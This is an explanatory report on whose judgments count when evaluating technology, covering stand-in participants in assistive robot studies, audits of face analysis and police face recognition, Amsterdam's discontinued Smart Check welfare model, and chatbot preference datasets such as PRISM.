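This is weak evidence that the groups agreed. With so few people, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 1.3 points or more in ease of use, and the students' average was within one point of the maximum. The statistics are also doubtful. The paper reports a p-value of 0.90 for ease of use, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nine times in ten, but the published averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.09. That doesn't establish a difference, though it makes one more plausible than the reported figure does.

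The groups did differ on speed. The robot took about 40 seconds to deliver each mouthful, and the students neither agreed nor disagreed that this was fast enough. Most of the people with motor impairments were satisfied with the same speed. They may have been judging it against their existing way of eating, which they rated less comfortable than the robot (2.88 versus 4.75). Students who can finish a bowl of yogurt in a minute or two on their own have a different standard. Age could also explain the difference, since the students were all under 30 and the other group averaged 49.

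A developer who listened only to the students might have worked on making the robot faster. People with motor impairments raised problems that the students were unlikely to notice. One person with numb fingers wanted physical buttons, while another with weak hands preferred the touchscreen. Many wanted help cutting food, which the robot could not do. One felt threatened when the robot's thick arm first approached her, whereas nearly all the students were very familiar with robots.

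Intended users also disagreed with one another. Henry Evans, who has severe motor impairments, fed himself with the robot at his home in California over three days. He wanted the robot to move faster. Each mouthful took him about 78 seconds, partly because he moved the cursor with a head tracker. The researchers suggest letting each person adjust the speed.

### Which measurements carry over

Stand-ins may be adequate for one measurement and misleading for another, even in the same experiment. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020), Nejati Javaremi and Argall had eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people use a robot arm made for powered wheelchairs. Each person did two household tasks, such as pouring cereal or unscrewing a jar, with three controls: a joystick, a set of head switches and a tube that responds to sips and puffs. The researchers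 looked for signs that a user was struggling, so that the arm's software could offer more help.

The injured and uninjured groups differed significantly in how difficult they found the tasks with the joystick. For uninjured people, the reported difficulty depended strongly on the type of control, while the injured group reported only a moderate difference between two of the three types. Testing only uninjured people could therefore have exaggerated how much the type of control matters.

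The commands sent to the arm were more alike between people with and without spinal injuries. Injury made no clear difference to how smoothly people gave commands or how often they switched between sets of movements. It did affect how often they sent commands, but only with the joystick. Nejati Javaremi and Argall conclude that software relying only on such commands could generally learn from both groups' combined data.

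That conclusion may be too generous, because the signals tracked reported difficulty less closely among injured people. The correlation between the number of switches and reported difficulty was 0.49 for uninjured people and 0.26 for injured people. For the time taken, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.29. Software trained mainly on uninjured people could rely too heavily on these signals and offer help at the wrong moments. But the study was small, so the gaps could be due to chance, and the injured participants were also older, with an average age of 45 compared with 27.

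Of the eight injured participants, one could not move the joystick because they had no control of their arms, and another could not use the head switches because they needed a neck brace. A study with only uninjured participants would have recorded all three controls as usable.

### Sighted raters and blind readers

Software that describes pictures to blind people raises a similar problem, since sighted people usually write the descriptions and judge their quality. In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021), 30 blind and 90 sighted readers ranked how useful they found four kinds of content in chart descriptions. *Sightation Counts* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups differed significantly in what they found most useful. The groups also differed in education, with a bachelor's degree the most common qualification among the blind readers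 and a high school diploma the most common among the sighted ones.

Kang and colleagues built Sightation, a dataset of AI-written descriptions of school science diagrams. A model described each diagram twice. It wrote the plain version from the picture alone. For the guided version, it first wrote questions and answers about the diagram, then used them to select what to include.

Thirty sighted people recruited online rated descriptions of about 1,000 diagrams. The researchers also recruited 17 teachers from schools for the blind, eight of whom were blind or had low vision. The table gives average ratings, from 1 to 5, for descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

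| Raters | Quality rated | Plain | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people recruited online | Succinctness | 3.56 | 4.04 |
| Sighted teachers | Succinctness | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Blind or low-vision teachers | Succinctness | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| Sighted teachers | Usefulness to blind readers | 3.35 | 3.40 |
| Blind or low-vision teachers | Usefulness as a summary | 2.95 | 3.33 |
| Blind or low-vision teachers | Usefulness for multiple-choice questions | 3.20 | 3.28 |
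| Blind or low-vision teachers | Usefulness for open-ended questions | 2.88 | 3.13 |

Both sighted groups considered the guided descriptions much more succinct, but the blind and low-vision teachers saw little improvement. They may have applied a stricter standard because someone listening to a paragraph can't skim it as a sighted reader can. However, the blind and low-vision teachers found the guided version clearly more useful as a summary and for open-ended questions, while sighted teachers expected it to be barely more useful to blind readers.

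The researchers did not test whether these differences between groups were larger than chance would produce. Each teacher received 40 diagrams, and every teacher average in the table is a multiple of one fortieth, allowing for rounding. Each set of ratings may therefore come from a single teacher, in which case the averages could reflect individual taste. Settling that would require a comparison with more blind readers.

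Kang and colleagues also tested whether sighted people's judgments could train a model to write better descriptions for blind readers. They trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL on the ratings and choices of the 30 sighted people, and blind and low-vision teachers rated the results. With the plain prompt, training raised the smaller model's usefulness for open-ended questions by about one standard deviation, a large effect, but lowered the larger model's by about 0.7. With the guided prompt, the larger model's usefulness fell by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

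Sighted feedback can therefore help blind readers, but a developer can't assume that it will. The experiment compared training on sighted people's judgments with no such training, not with training on blind people's judgments, so it can't show how much better the models might have become if blind readers had chosen between the descriptions.

Blind readers could not have done all the rating, however, because judging a description's accuracy requires comparing it with the diagram. The researchers therefore asked sighted people to assess accuracy and completeness, and blind and low-vision teachers to assess usefulness in class. This division was sensible, since each group assessed what it could judge better than the other.

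### Why researchers use stand-ins

Nearly half of user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the disability the robot is meant for, according to *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024). The paper gives mostly practical reasons. Universities recruit many participants from their own students, and barriers to higher education keep many disabled people out of that group. Disabled participants may also have to book a carer and an accessible vehicle and rearrange meals and medicines around the visit, which takes longer than a typical research schedule allows.

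Nanavati and colleagues describe ways around these obstacles from three projects of their own. In one, 10 people with motor impairments used their own computers to operate a distant robot as it did kitchen tasks. Participants in such a study don't have to travel, but it can't show how they would feel with a robot arm close to their face. Another team rented a booth at a trade fair for rehabilitation and care, where 24 people with varied impairments tried a robot arm over four days. Noise, changing light and poor wireless connections made the work harder, and the team lost participants with each breakdown because it could not reschedule them.

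Researchers can also work with a few people for much longer. Long-term partners taught the teams that the strength of a person's voice can vary from day to day, which affects how well speech controls work. Researchers could easily miss that in a single visit. But the partners in all three projects were technology enthusiasts, and some had approached the researchers, so they may be more patient with an awkward machine than other users.

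*Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (Markelius, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) shows that intended users need not be so hard to recruit when they already attend the university. The team recruited 31 disabled students at Cambridge through support services, mailing lists and accessibility networks. In earlier work with disabled students, they had identified two jobs for a robot: directing students to information and helping them talk through a problem.

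Each student tried both jobs with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, and with a voice-only speaker running the same dialogue software. They also did comparable tasks on a laptop. The students found the robot more understanding than the speaker. Because every student tried every version, differences between students could not explain the result, which makes a small group more informative.

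The study had no non-disabled participants, so it can't show whether students without disabilities would have reacted differently. The group also didn't represent disabled students in general. Twelve reported a long-term mental health condition, 12 a specific learning difference and eight autism, but only two reported a mobility difficulty. All attended one selective university, and 24 were postgraduates.

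Even a study that recruits intended users can leave out those with the greatest need. The eight people with motor impairments who tried the feeding robot were all comfortable using a touchscreen, and the researchers invited only people who could eat the chosen food without difficulty. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who cannot use their hands or who have trouble swallowing. May, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Participant Recruitment in Accessibility Research*, add that researchers may overburden some participants while missing much of the diversity of disabled communities.

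### When a stand-in is defensible

The case for using stand-ins is strongest when the intended users' disability has little effect on the measurement. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) first describes a test of whether a new feeding utensil could pick up, carry and release food, then reports the reactions of four residents with mobility limitations. The first test required no disabled participants, and asking them to watch hundreds of scoops would have wasted their time. The residents were the right people to judge whether the utensil was comfortable in the mouth.

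It also makes sense to run early safety tests on people other than the intended users. One of the researchers behind the feeding robot ate with it on 22 days before the eight people with motor impairments visited the laboratory. The robot failed in 16 of 444 attempts, for reasons that included camera faults, false alarms and collisions between its tools. The team used this experience to make it more reliable. It is fairer for a researcher to face an untried robot arm first than for someone who may be unable to move away from it. But because able-bodied people can move away, a good safety record with them does not establish that a robot is safe for people who cannot.

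Stand-ins can also save intended users' time for the questions that only they can answer. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) describes a robot arm that people direct by looking at objects. The researchers drew on community feedback about the design, then had people without motor impairments try the physical arm in a "Wizard of Oz" test, in which a person behind the scenes does part of the software's work. Such a test can reveal confusing steps before the team builds the full system, but these participants can't say whether the arm would tire someone who relies on eye movements all day.

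Before using stand-ins to judge comfort, difficulty or usefulness, researchers should compare them with intended users on the same task. If the two groups agree closely, stand-ins can provide a larger sample than a small population of users could. The comparison needs enough participants to detect a difference that would matter, and the feeding study had too few. Researchers should also repeat the comparison when the task changes, since Nejati Javaremi and Argall found both similarities and differences within one experiment.

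### People who share a space with a robot

Robots also affect bystanders, who share a space with them but don't operate or rely on them. Researchers can easily overlook bystanders because they normally recruit people to interact with the robot. In their review, Seaborn and colleagues recorded participants' age, nationality, disability and other traits, but not their relation to the robot, so the review does not show how often researchers asked bystanders anything.

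Markelius and colleagues consider the robot Pepper well suited to common areas and student services, where bystanders would meet it often. The 31 students rated their privacy concerns after individual sessions. Those ratings are useful for judging how the students would feel about confiding in Pepper, but they don't show whether students waiting nearby would mind a robot that listens for speech, or whether someone would discuss a disability with it where others could overhear.

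Families and carers are more closely involved with assistive robots, but their interests can differ from the user's. The feeding robot's designers hoped to reduce the burden on carers, but the ratings they report come from the people it fed. A carer may find that setting up the robot, filling its bowl and cleaning it takes as long as helping with the meal. The user might still prefer the robot because it gives them more independence. A study would have to ask both people to find this conflict.

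A robot can also benefit someone who does not control it. Nanavati and colleagues describe a project that brought a mobile robot to the home of a man with motor impairments, who wanted to use it to play with his granddaughter. In their account of this one family, she had barely acknowledged him before, but the two developed a relationship after three play sessions. A rating of how easily he could steer the robot would not have measured that change.

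Bystanders are usually easier to recruit than disabled users, since a researcher can approach whoever is in the cafeteria or corridor. However, they may not represent others who use the same space. If a delivery robot stops at the foot of a ramp, passers-by who take the stairs may truthfully report that it was not in their way, even though it would have blocked a wheelchair user.

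## Fairness audits of face analysis and of a welfare screening model

People whose photographs come up in a police search, or whose welfare applications a computer marks as suspicious, may never learn that software was involved, whereas a wheelchair user can see the delivery robot blocking a ramp. A police force or a city chooses the software, but its errors affect other people. Auditors can reveal some of these errors by reporting results separately for each group, if the test includes enough people from each. Robot researchers often left out disabled people, and the standard photographs for testing face analysis included few dark-skinned women.

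### Whose faces were in the test photographs

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. It first examined two benchmarks, which are shared sets of photographs that developers use to test such programs. The US standards institute NIST had released one, IJB-A, in 2015 as a geographically diverse set of photographs of 500 public figures. The other, Adience, contained photographs of 2,284 people.

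One of the researchers classified the faces on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". IJB-A was 79.6 percent lighter-skinned and Adience 86.2 percent. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of IJB-A and 7.4 percent of Adience, while lighter-skinned men made up 59.4 and 41.6 percent.

The way researchers collect photographs can produce such an imbalance. Many large collections begin with software that finds faces in online images, so if the software tends to miss faces with dark skin, the resulting benchmark will lack them. LFW, an older benchmark of celebrity faces, was about 78 percent male and 84 percent White. The developers of one face recognition system reported 97.35 percent accuracy on it without giving separate results by race or gender.

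Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin types and high proportions of women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each skin type. The researchers inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the commercial programs did.

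### How a good average hid a large error

The researchers ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of each group whose gender each program got wrong.

| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
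| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines its error rate as the share of wrong answers among faces given a particular label. Its other figures fit only if the rate is the share of each group that the program got wrong.)

A buyer who saw only the last row would learn that IBM's program was right about 88 percent of the time. The overall figure is an average of the four groups, weighted by their shares of the photographs:

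0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1 percent

Darker-skinned women account for 7.4 of these 12.1 points, or 61 percent of the errors. The older benchmarks would have hidden the problem even better. If IBM's program had made the same errors on a set with IJB-A's mix of people, the calculation would be:

0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1 percent

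The program would then appear to be about 95 percent accurate, although it still misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Microsoft's overall error would fall to 2.2 percent and Face++'s to 3.3 percent. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and IJB-A's less formal photographs would probably have caused more errors in every group. None of the three companies included benchmark results for these programs in its documentation, so buyers did not have even a misleading average.

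Photo quality could have explained the gap, because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis for South Africa alone, whose portraits were consistent and included many lighter-skinned and many darker-skinned people. Microsoft's program made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women. The South African portraits included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the zero error rate for that group is uncertain, but photo quality is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

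The audit did not establish why the programs failed. The companies did not disclose their training photographs. Skin colour cannot be the whole explanation, because Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers suggest that certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender, which may vary with skin colour, were also less common in the training data.

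### What the companies changed

IBM, Microsoft and Face++ responded with new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested these on the same portraits and found that overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Microsoft's program therefore misclassified at most about 3 percent of these women, while the other two still misclassified at least 4 percent.

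The re-audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's program had an overall error rate of 8.66 percent and misclassified 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women. The figures for Kairos were 6.60 and 22.50 percent. The contrast with the companies named in the first audit suggests that public criticism prompted those companies to act, although they may have been planning improvements anyway. They also knew what kind of test to expect. A program that does well on official portraits may still fail on a dim or blurred photograph, so the new scores are better evidence that those companies could reduce the gap than that they had removed it everywhere.

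### From guessing gender to recognizing a person

Police searches use face recognition, which is a different task from guessing gender. The software compares two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. NIST distinguishes false negatives, in which the software fails to match two photographs of one person, from false positives, in which it matches photographs of two different people. A false negative may let a culprit go unnoticed, while a false positive can make an innocent person a suspect.

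In 2019 NIST found that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested worked better for some demographic groups than others. The size of the gap depended on the algorithm, how operators used it and the photographs they gave it. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics* notes that NIST also urged caution in drawing conclusions from work such as Buolamwini's. That caution is fair, since a program can be bad at guessing gender and still good at matching faces.

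The gaps can be very large. The software vendor Verihubs cites an example from NIST's 2022 report. An operator sets the software so that it confuses two Polish men aged 35 to 50 once in 25,000 comparisons. At that setting, it confuses two Nigerian women over 65 about once in 35, roughly 700 times as often. Verihubs chose this example as the clearest illustration, so gaps between other groups are probably smaller.

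NIST still publishes separate results for each algorithm. Its *FRTE Demographics* includes a table, last updated in March 2025, of how both kinds of error vary by age, sex and race when software compares two photographs. Age estimation, which is closer to the task in the 2018 audit, has improved more recently. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest programs in May 2026. These age-estimation results do not show whether a police force's recognition software has improved.

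### The people in a police search

When police use face recognition, the department is the customer and its investigators are the users. Victims of crime and the wider public can benefit if the search finds the right person. The affected third parties are the people in the database, most of whom have no part in the case. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 investigation which found that at least 117 million Americans were in such databases, and that police were more likely to stop African Americans and run face searches on them.

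Equal error rates would therefore not produce an equal burden. In an invented example, police run 100 searches for suspects from one group and 300 for suspects from another group of the same size. If 2 percent of searches in each group point to an innocent person, the first group has two such cases and the second has six. An audit of the software alone would find the same 2 percent error rate for both groups.

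The way police use the results matters too. NIST slides contrast criminal investigations with automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, where false positives must be rare because staff seldom intervene. An investigator can instead review a list of the closest faces. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and their safety depends on how well the police check each lead.

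The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a case in which that check failed. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match, although she was eight months pregnant and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not. Better software might have kept her off the list of possible matches, but the police already had evidence that she was the wrong person.

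By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. The true number may be higher, since a person may never learn that an arrest began with a face search. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran. The cases show what officers do with a match and how the arrest harms the person, which laboratory tests leave out.

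Private companies can put people in a similar position. The Federation of American Scientists also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition on customers to protect its stores from shoplifters. Staff confronted customers after false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, citing, among other things, more false positives in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

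### Amsterdam's case for a welfare algorithm

Amsterdam's officials knew about such failures when they began designing a welfare algorithm in 2019. That year the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

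The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, recounts the city's attempt to build a fairer welfare screening model, called Smart Check. The magazine investigated the project with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data, so it ran tests on that data for them.

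Caseworkers in Amsterdam already screened every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said the city had "wrongly harassed people" in such cases. Officials wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those they investigated.

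Amsterdam also wanted to protect applicants from debt, because people who receive too much must repay the excess. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes this as the aim, rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city estimated that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check would replace only the first screening. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the Municipality of Amsterdam explains that one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The officials had a serious case for the model, because they were comparing it with caseworkers who also made mistakes and they planned to test it before relying on it.

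### How the model worked

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers chose a model that lets staff see which information raised a score. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity.

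Leaving out nationality did not guarantee equal treatment, since other information could still be related to it. The model, which would screen applications from residents in need of money, also learned from the past judgments of investigators employed by the city. If those investigators had been too quick to find fault with migrants, the model could learn to do the same.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several ways of measuring the algorithm's fairness. The table gives results for the original model.

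| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Applicants flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

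Three measures suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. But it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken.

The city chose to equalize the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so each group should bear them in proportion to its size. That is a reasonable choice, but it leaves a different inequality. The figures in the table imply that 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the non-Dutch had nothing to investigate. Suppose the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7 percent, the same as for Dutch applicants. The false positive rates would then be:

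Dutch: 13.7 / 53.0 ≈ 26 percent

Non-Dutch: 13.7 / 40.3 ≈ 34 percent

A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still face a higher risk of investigation. If the model still correctly flagged the same number of non-Dutch applicants, the gap in the false discovery rate would grow from about 6 points to 12. No adjustment could equalize all four measures between the groups as long as the groups differ in how many people need investigating and the model sometimes flags the wrong ones. The city decided which inequality mattered most.

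### Correcting the bias on paper

In May 2022 the city examined how the original model handled recent applications. Investigators rechecked those it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city applied the same test to its caseworkers, which few organizations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This supported the model developers' claim that human screening was biased too.

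They then retrained the model after changing the weight of each past case. Cases in which investigators had found a problem counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the nationality was Western. For cases without a problem, the weighting was reversed. This weakened any link the model had learned between problems and the characteristics of non-Western applicants.

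After this reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. The city did not try to correct differences by gender or parenthood. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap widened. In internal tests, however, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, and the city decided to try it on live applications.

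### What the welfare recipients objected to

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, and they met with it twice more. The council's comments led the city to use fewer pieces of information and to leave out age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

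The council sent this letter two months before the city found that the first model was biased. The Gender Shades audit had found unequal errors, which the companies could address by making their programs more accurate for dark-skinned women. The council, however, disputed whether Amsterdam should have the system at all. Even if the model made equally few mistakes in every group, it would still rate each applicant as a possible suspect by comparing them with people the city had investigated before.

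Error rates have some bearing on whether a system is proportionate. A model that halved needless home visits would be easier to defend than one that doubled them. The council's 3 percent figure also covers only fraud, whereas Smart Check looked for any serious error in an application, including honest mistakes. But no measurement can determine how much intrusion is acceptable in return for finding those errors, because that depends on what people think a city owes residents who ask it for help.

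Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also thought the project's basic premise was wrong. He questioned whether the city should use past behaviour to predict what its citizens would do. He suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would use similar technology and still make mistakes, but a mistake would lead to an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

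Officials could argue that the city had to screen applications somehow, and that refusing the model meant keeping biased caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the council would ever have agreed. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group and that members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said "we distrusted it from the start". She knew that caseworkers discriminated, but she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients.

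In Coyne's terms, the city treated the council as a source of evidence rather than an authority. The city accepted its advice on the model's design but not on whether to proceed. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, later cited the project as an example of citizen participation and described the council's input as valuable. That passage omits the council's call to stop. The elected city council also had little influence. Its members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

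### Whether other people can speak for claimants

The fifteen committee members, several of them advocates, may not have thought like the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, but surveys elsewhere suggest that the committee's caution was not unusual. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) questioned 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. Respondents faced a choice, for example, between a human official who would decide a claim in eight weeks and an AI system that would decide sooner but wrongly reject more people (Max Planck Society, *Automatically disadvantaged*, 2025).

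Most people would accept a small loss of accuracy for a faster decision, but claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits, roughly the same share as in the population, so its average mostly reflects the views of people who will not have claims decided by the system. The British survey avoided this by recruiting roughly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants.

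The researchers also asked each group to predict the other's answers. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that non-claimants in the British sample overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points on average. Claimants predicted non-claimants' answers accurately. Paying non-claimants for accurate guesses did not remove their error, and knowing a claimant or having received other benefits did not clearly help.

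The error was modest, and the scenarios were hypothetical. They also involved AI deciding claims, whereas Smart Check only chose which applications to investigate. The surveys cannot show what Amsterdam's recipients wanted, but they are a good reason to ask recipients directly rather than rely on officials who believe they understand them. Offering a right of appeal to a human reassured respondents only slightly.

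### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, so a wrong flag could now lead to an investigation. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's register gives April to July.) The model was meant to reduce investigations, but it flagged more applicants than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

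The bias also returned in the opposite direction, so the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a disparity the city had not checked for.

The training data probably caused part of the problem. Investigators had found something worth investigating in more than half of the past cases, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on so many problem cases could easily overestimate how many there were among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

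Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women, a relative gap of 22 percent. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that wide would still occur about one time in six. The real shares may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation for the same relative gap. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain, because the accounts conflict. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced human screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

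De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

The officials deserve credit for stopping, and for giving outsiders the records that revealed their failure. But they stopped because of the pilot's results, not because they accepted the Participation Council's objection. If the model had passed, the city could have continued against the council's wishes. Ending the pilot also returned applicants to the caseworkers whose bias the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city has repeatedly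 postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council by repealing the rules that had established it. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) attributes the repeal to an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A year later, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor with six to twelve members, appointed by the city's executive. Members of the old council cannot join because, the city says, other people should get a turn. The new council can offer advice on plans while officials are still preparing them, and the executive must consider that advice if it arrives on time but does not have to follow it.

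## Preference data collected from a chosen public

Amsterdam submitted its welfare algorithm to a standing committee. Some AI researchers instead choose which public they want to hear from, recruit people to match it, and then collect their judgments. The table lists four attempts to do this for chatbots.

| Project | People | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Answered a survey, then rated answers in their own conversations | A public dataset |
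| Community Alignment (Meta) | 3,603 people in five countries | Chose the best of four answers | A public dataset |
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project) | 1,002 Americans | Proposed principles and voted on them | An experimental model |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four answers to prompts that OpenAI chose | New wording in a policy document |

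### Who counted as the public

PRISM's participants came from Prolific, the platform that later built the HUMAINE ranking. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that Prolific could match samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender only in the United Kingdom and the United States, and only for samples of at least 300. Elsewhere the researchers ran 33 studies, one per country, with quotas to stop Prolific's many European workers from crowding out other participants. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

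All the participants spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still leans White, Western and educated. As with HUMAINE's panel, quotas and post-stratification do not correct for differences between people who sign up and people who don't. For example, a Kenyan who does paid online studies in English may have more in common with a Prolific worker in Leeds than with a Kenyan farmer.

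Meta's Community Alignment dataset did better on language. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 66 percent of its comparisons are in languages other than English. Meta hired raters living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The full group of 3,603 raters does not mirror any population. The researchers selected 2,215 of them to balance age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but avoid calling even this subset representative.

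Anthropic and its partner wanted a representative sample of American adults and recruited it through PureSpectrum, a survey company. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample matched on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not match it on race because they relied on PureSpectrum's demographic records.

They also screened out people who knew little about AI. According to Anthropic's 2023 post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, applicants had to report having discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and having read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, participants had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had used or heard of ChatGPT by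 March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently talked and read about AI. The sample is better described as Americans who already followed AI, and the people it left out may also have to use a chatbot at their bank or doctor's office.

### How PRISM's rankings depended on the sample

PRISM's participants first said what they wanted from a chatbot in general. They then had up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

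Because the dataset links each rating to the rater's survey answers, it shows how well people's general principles predict their judgments. The qualities that participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for preferring a particular reply. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Whatever the cause, a developer that asks people for principles may end up with a different chatbot from one that asks them to choose between answers.

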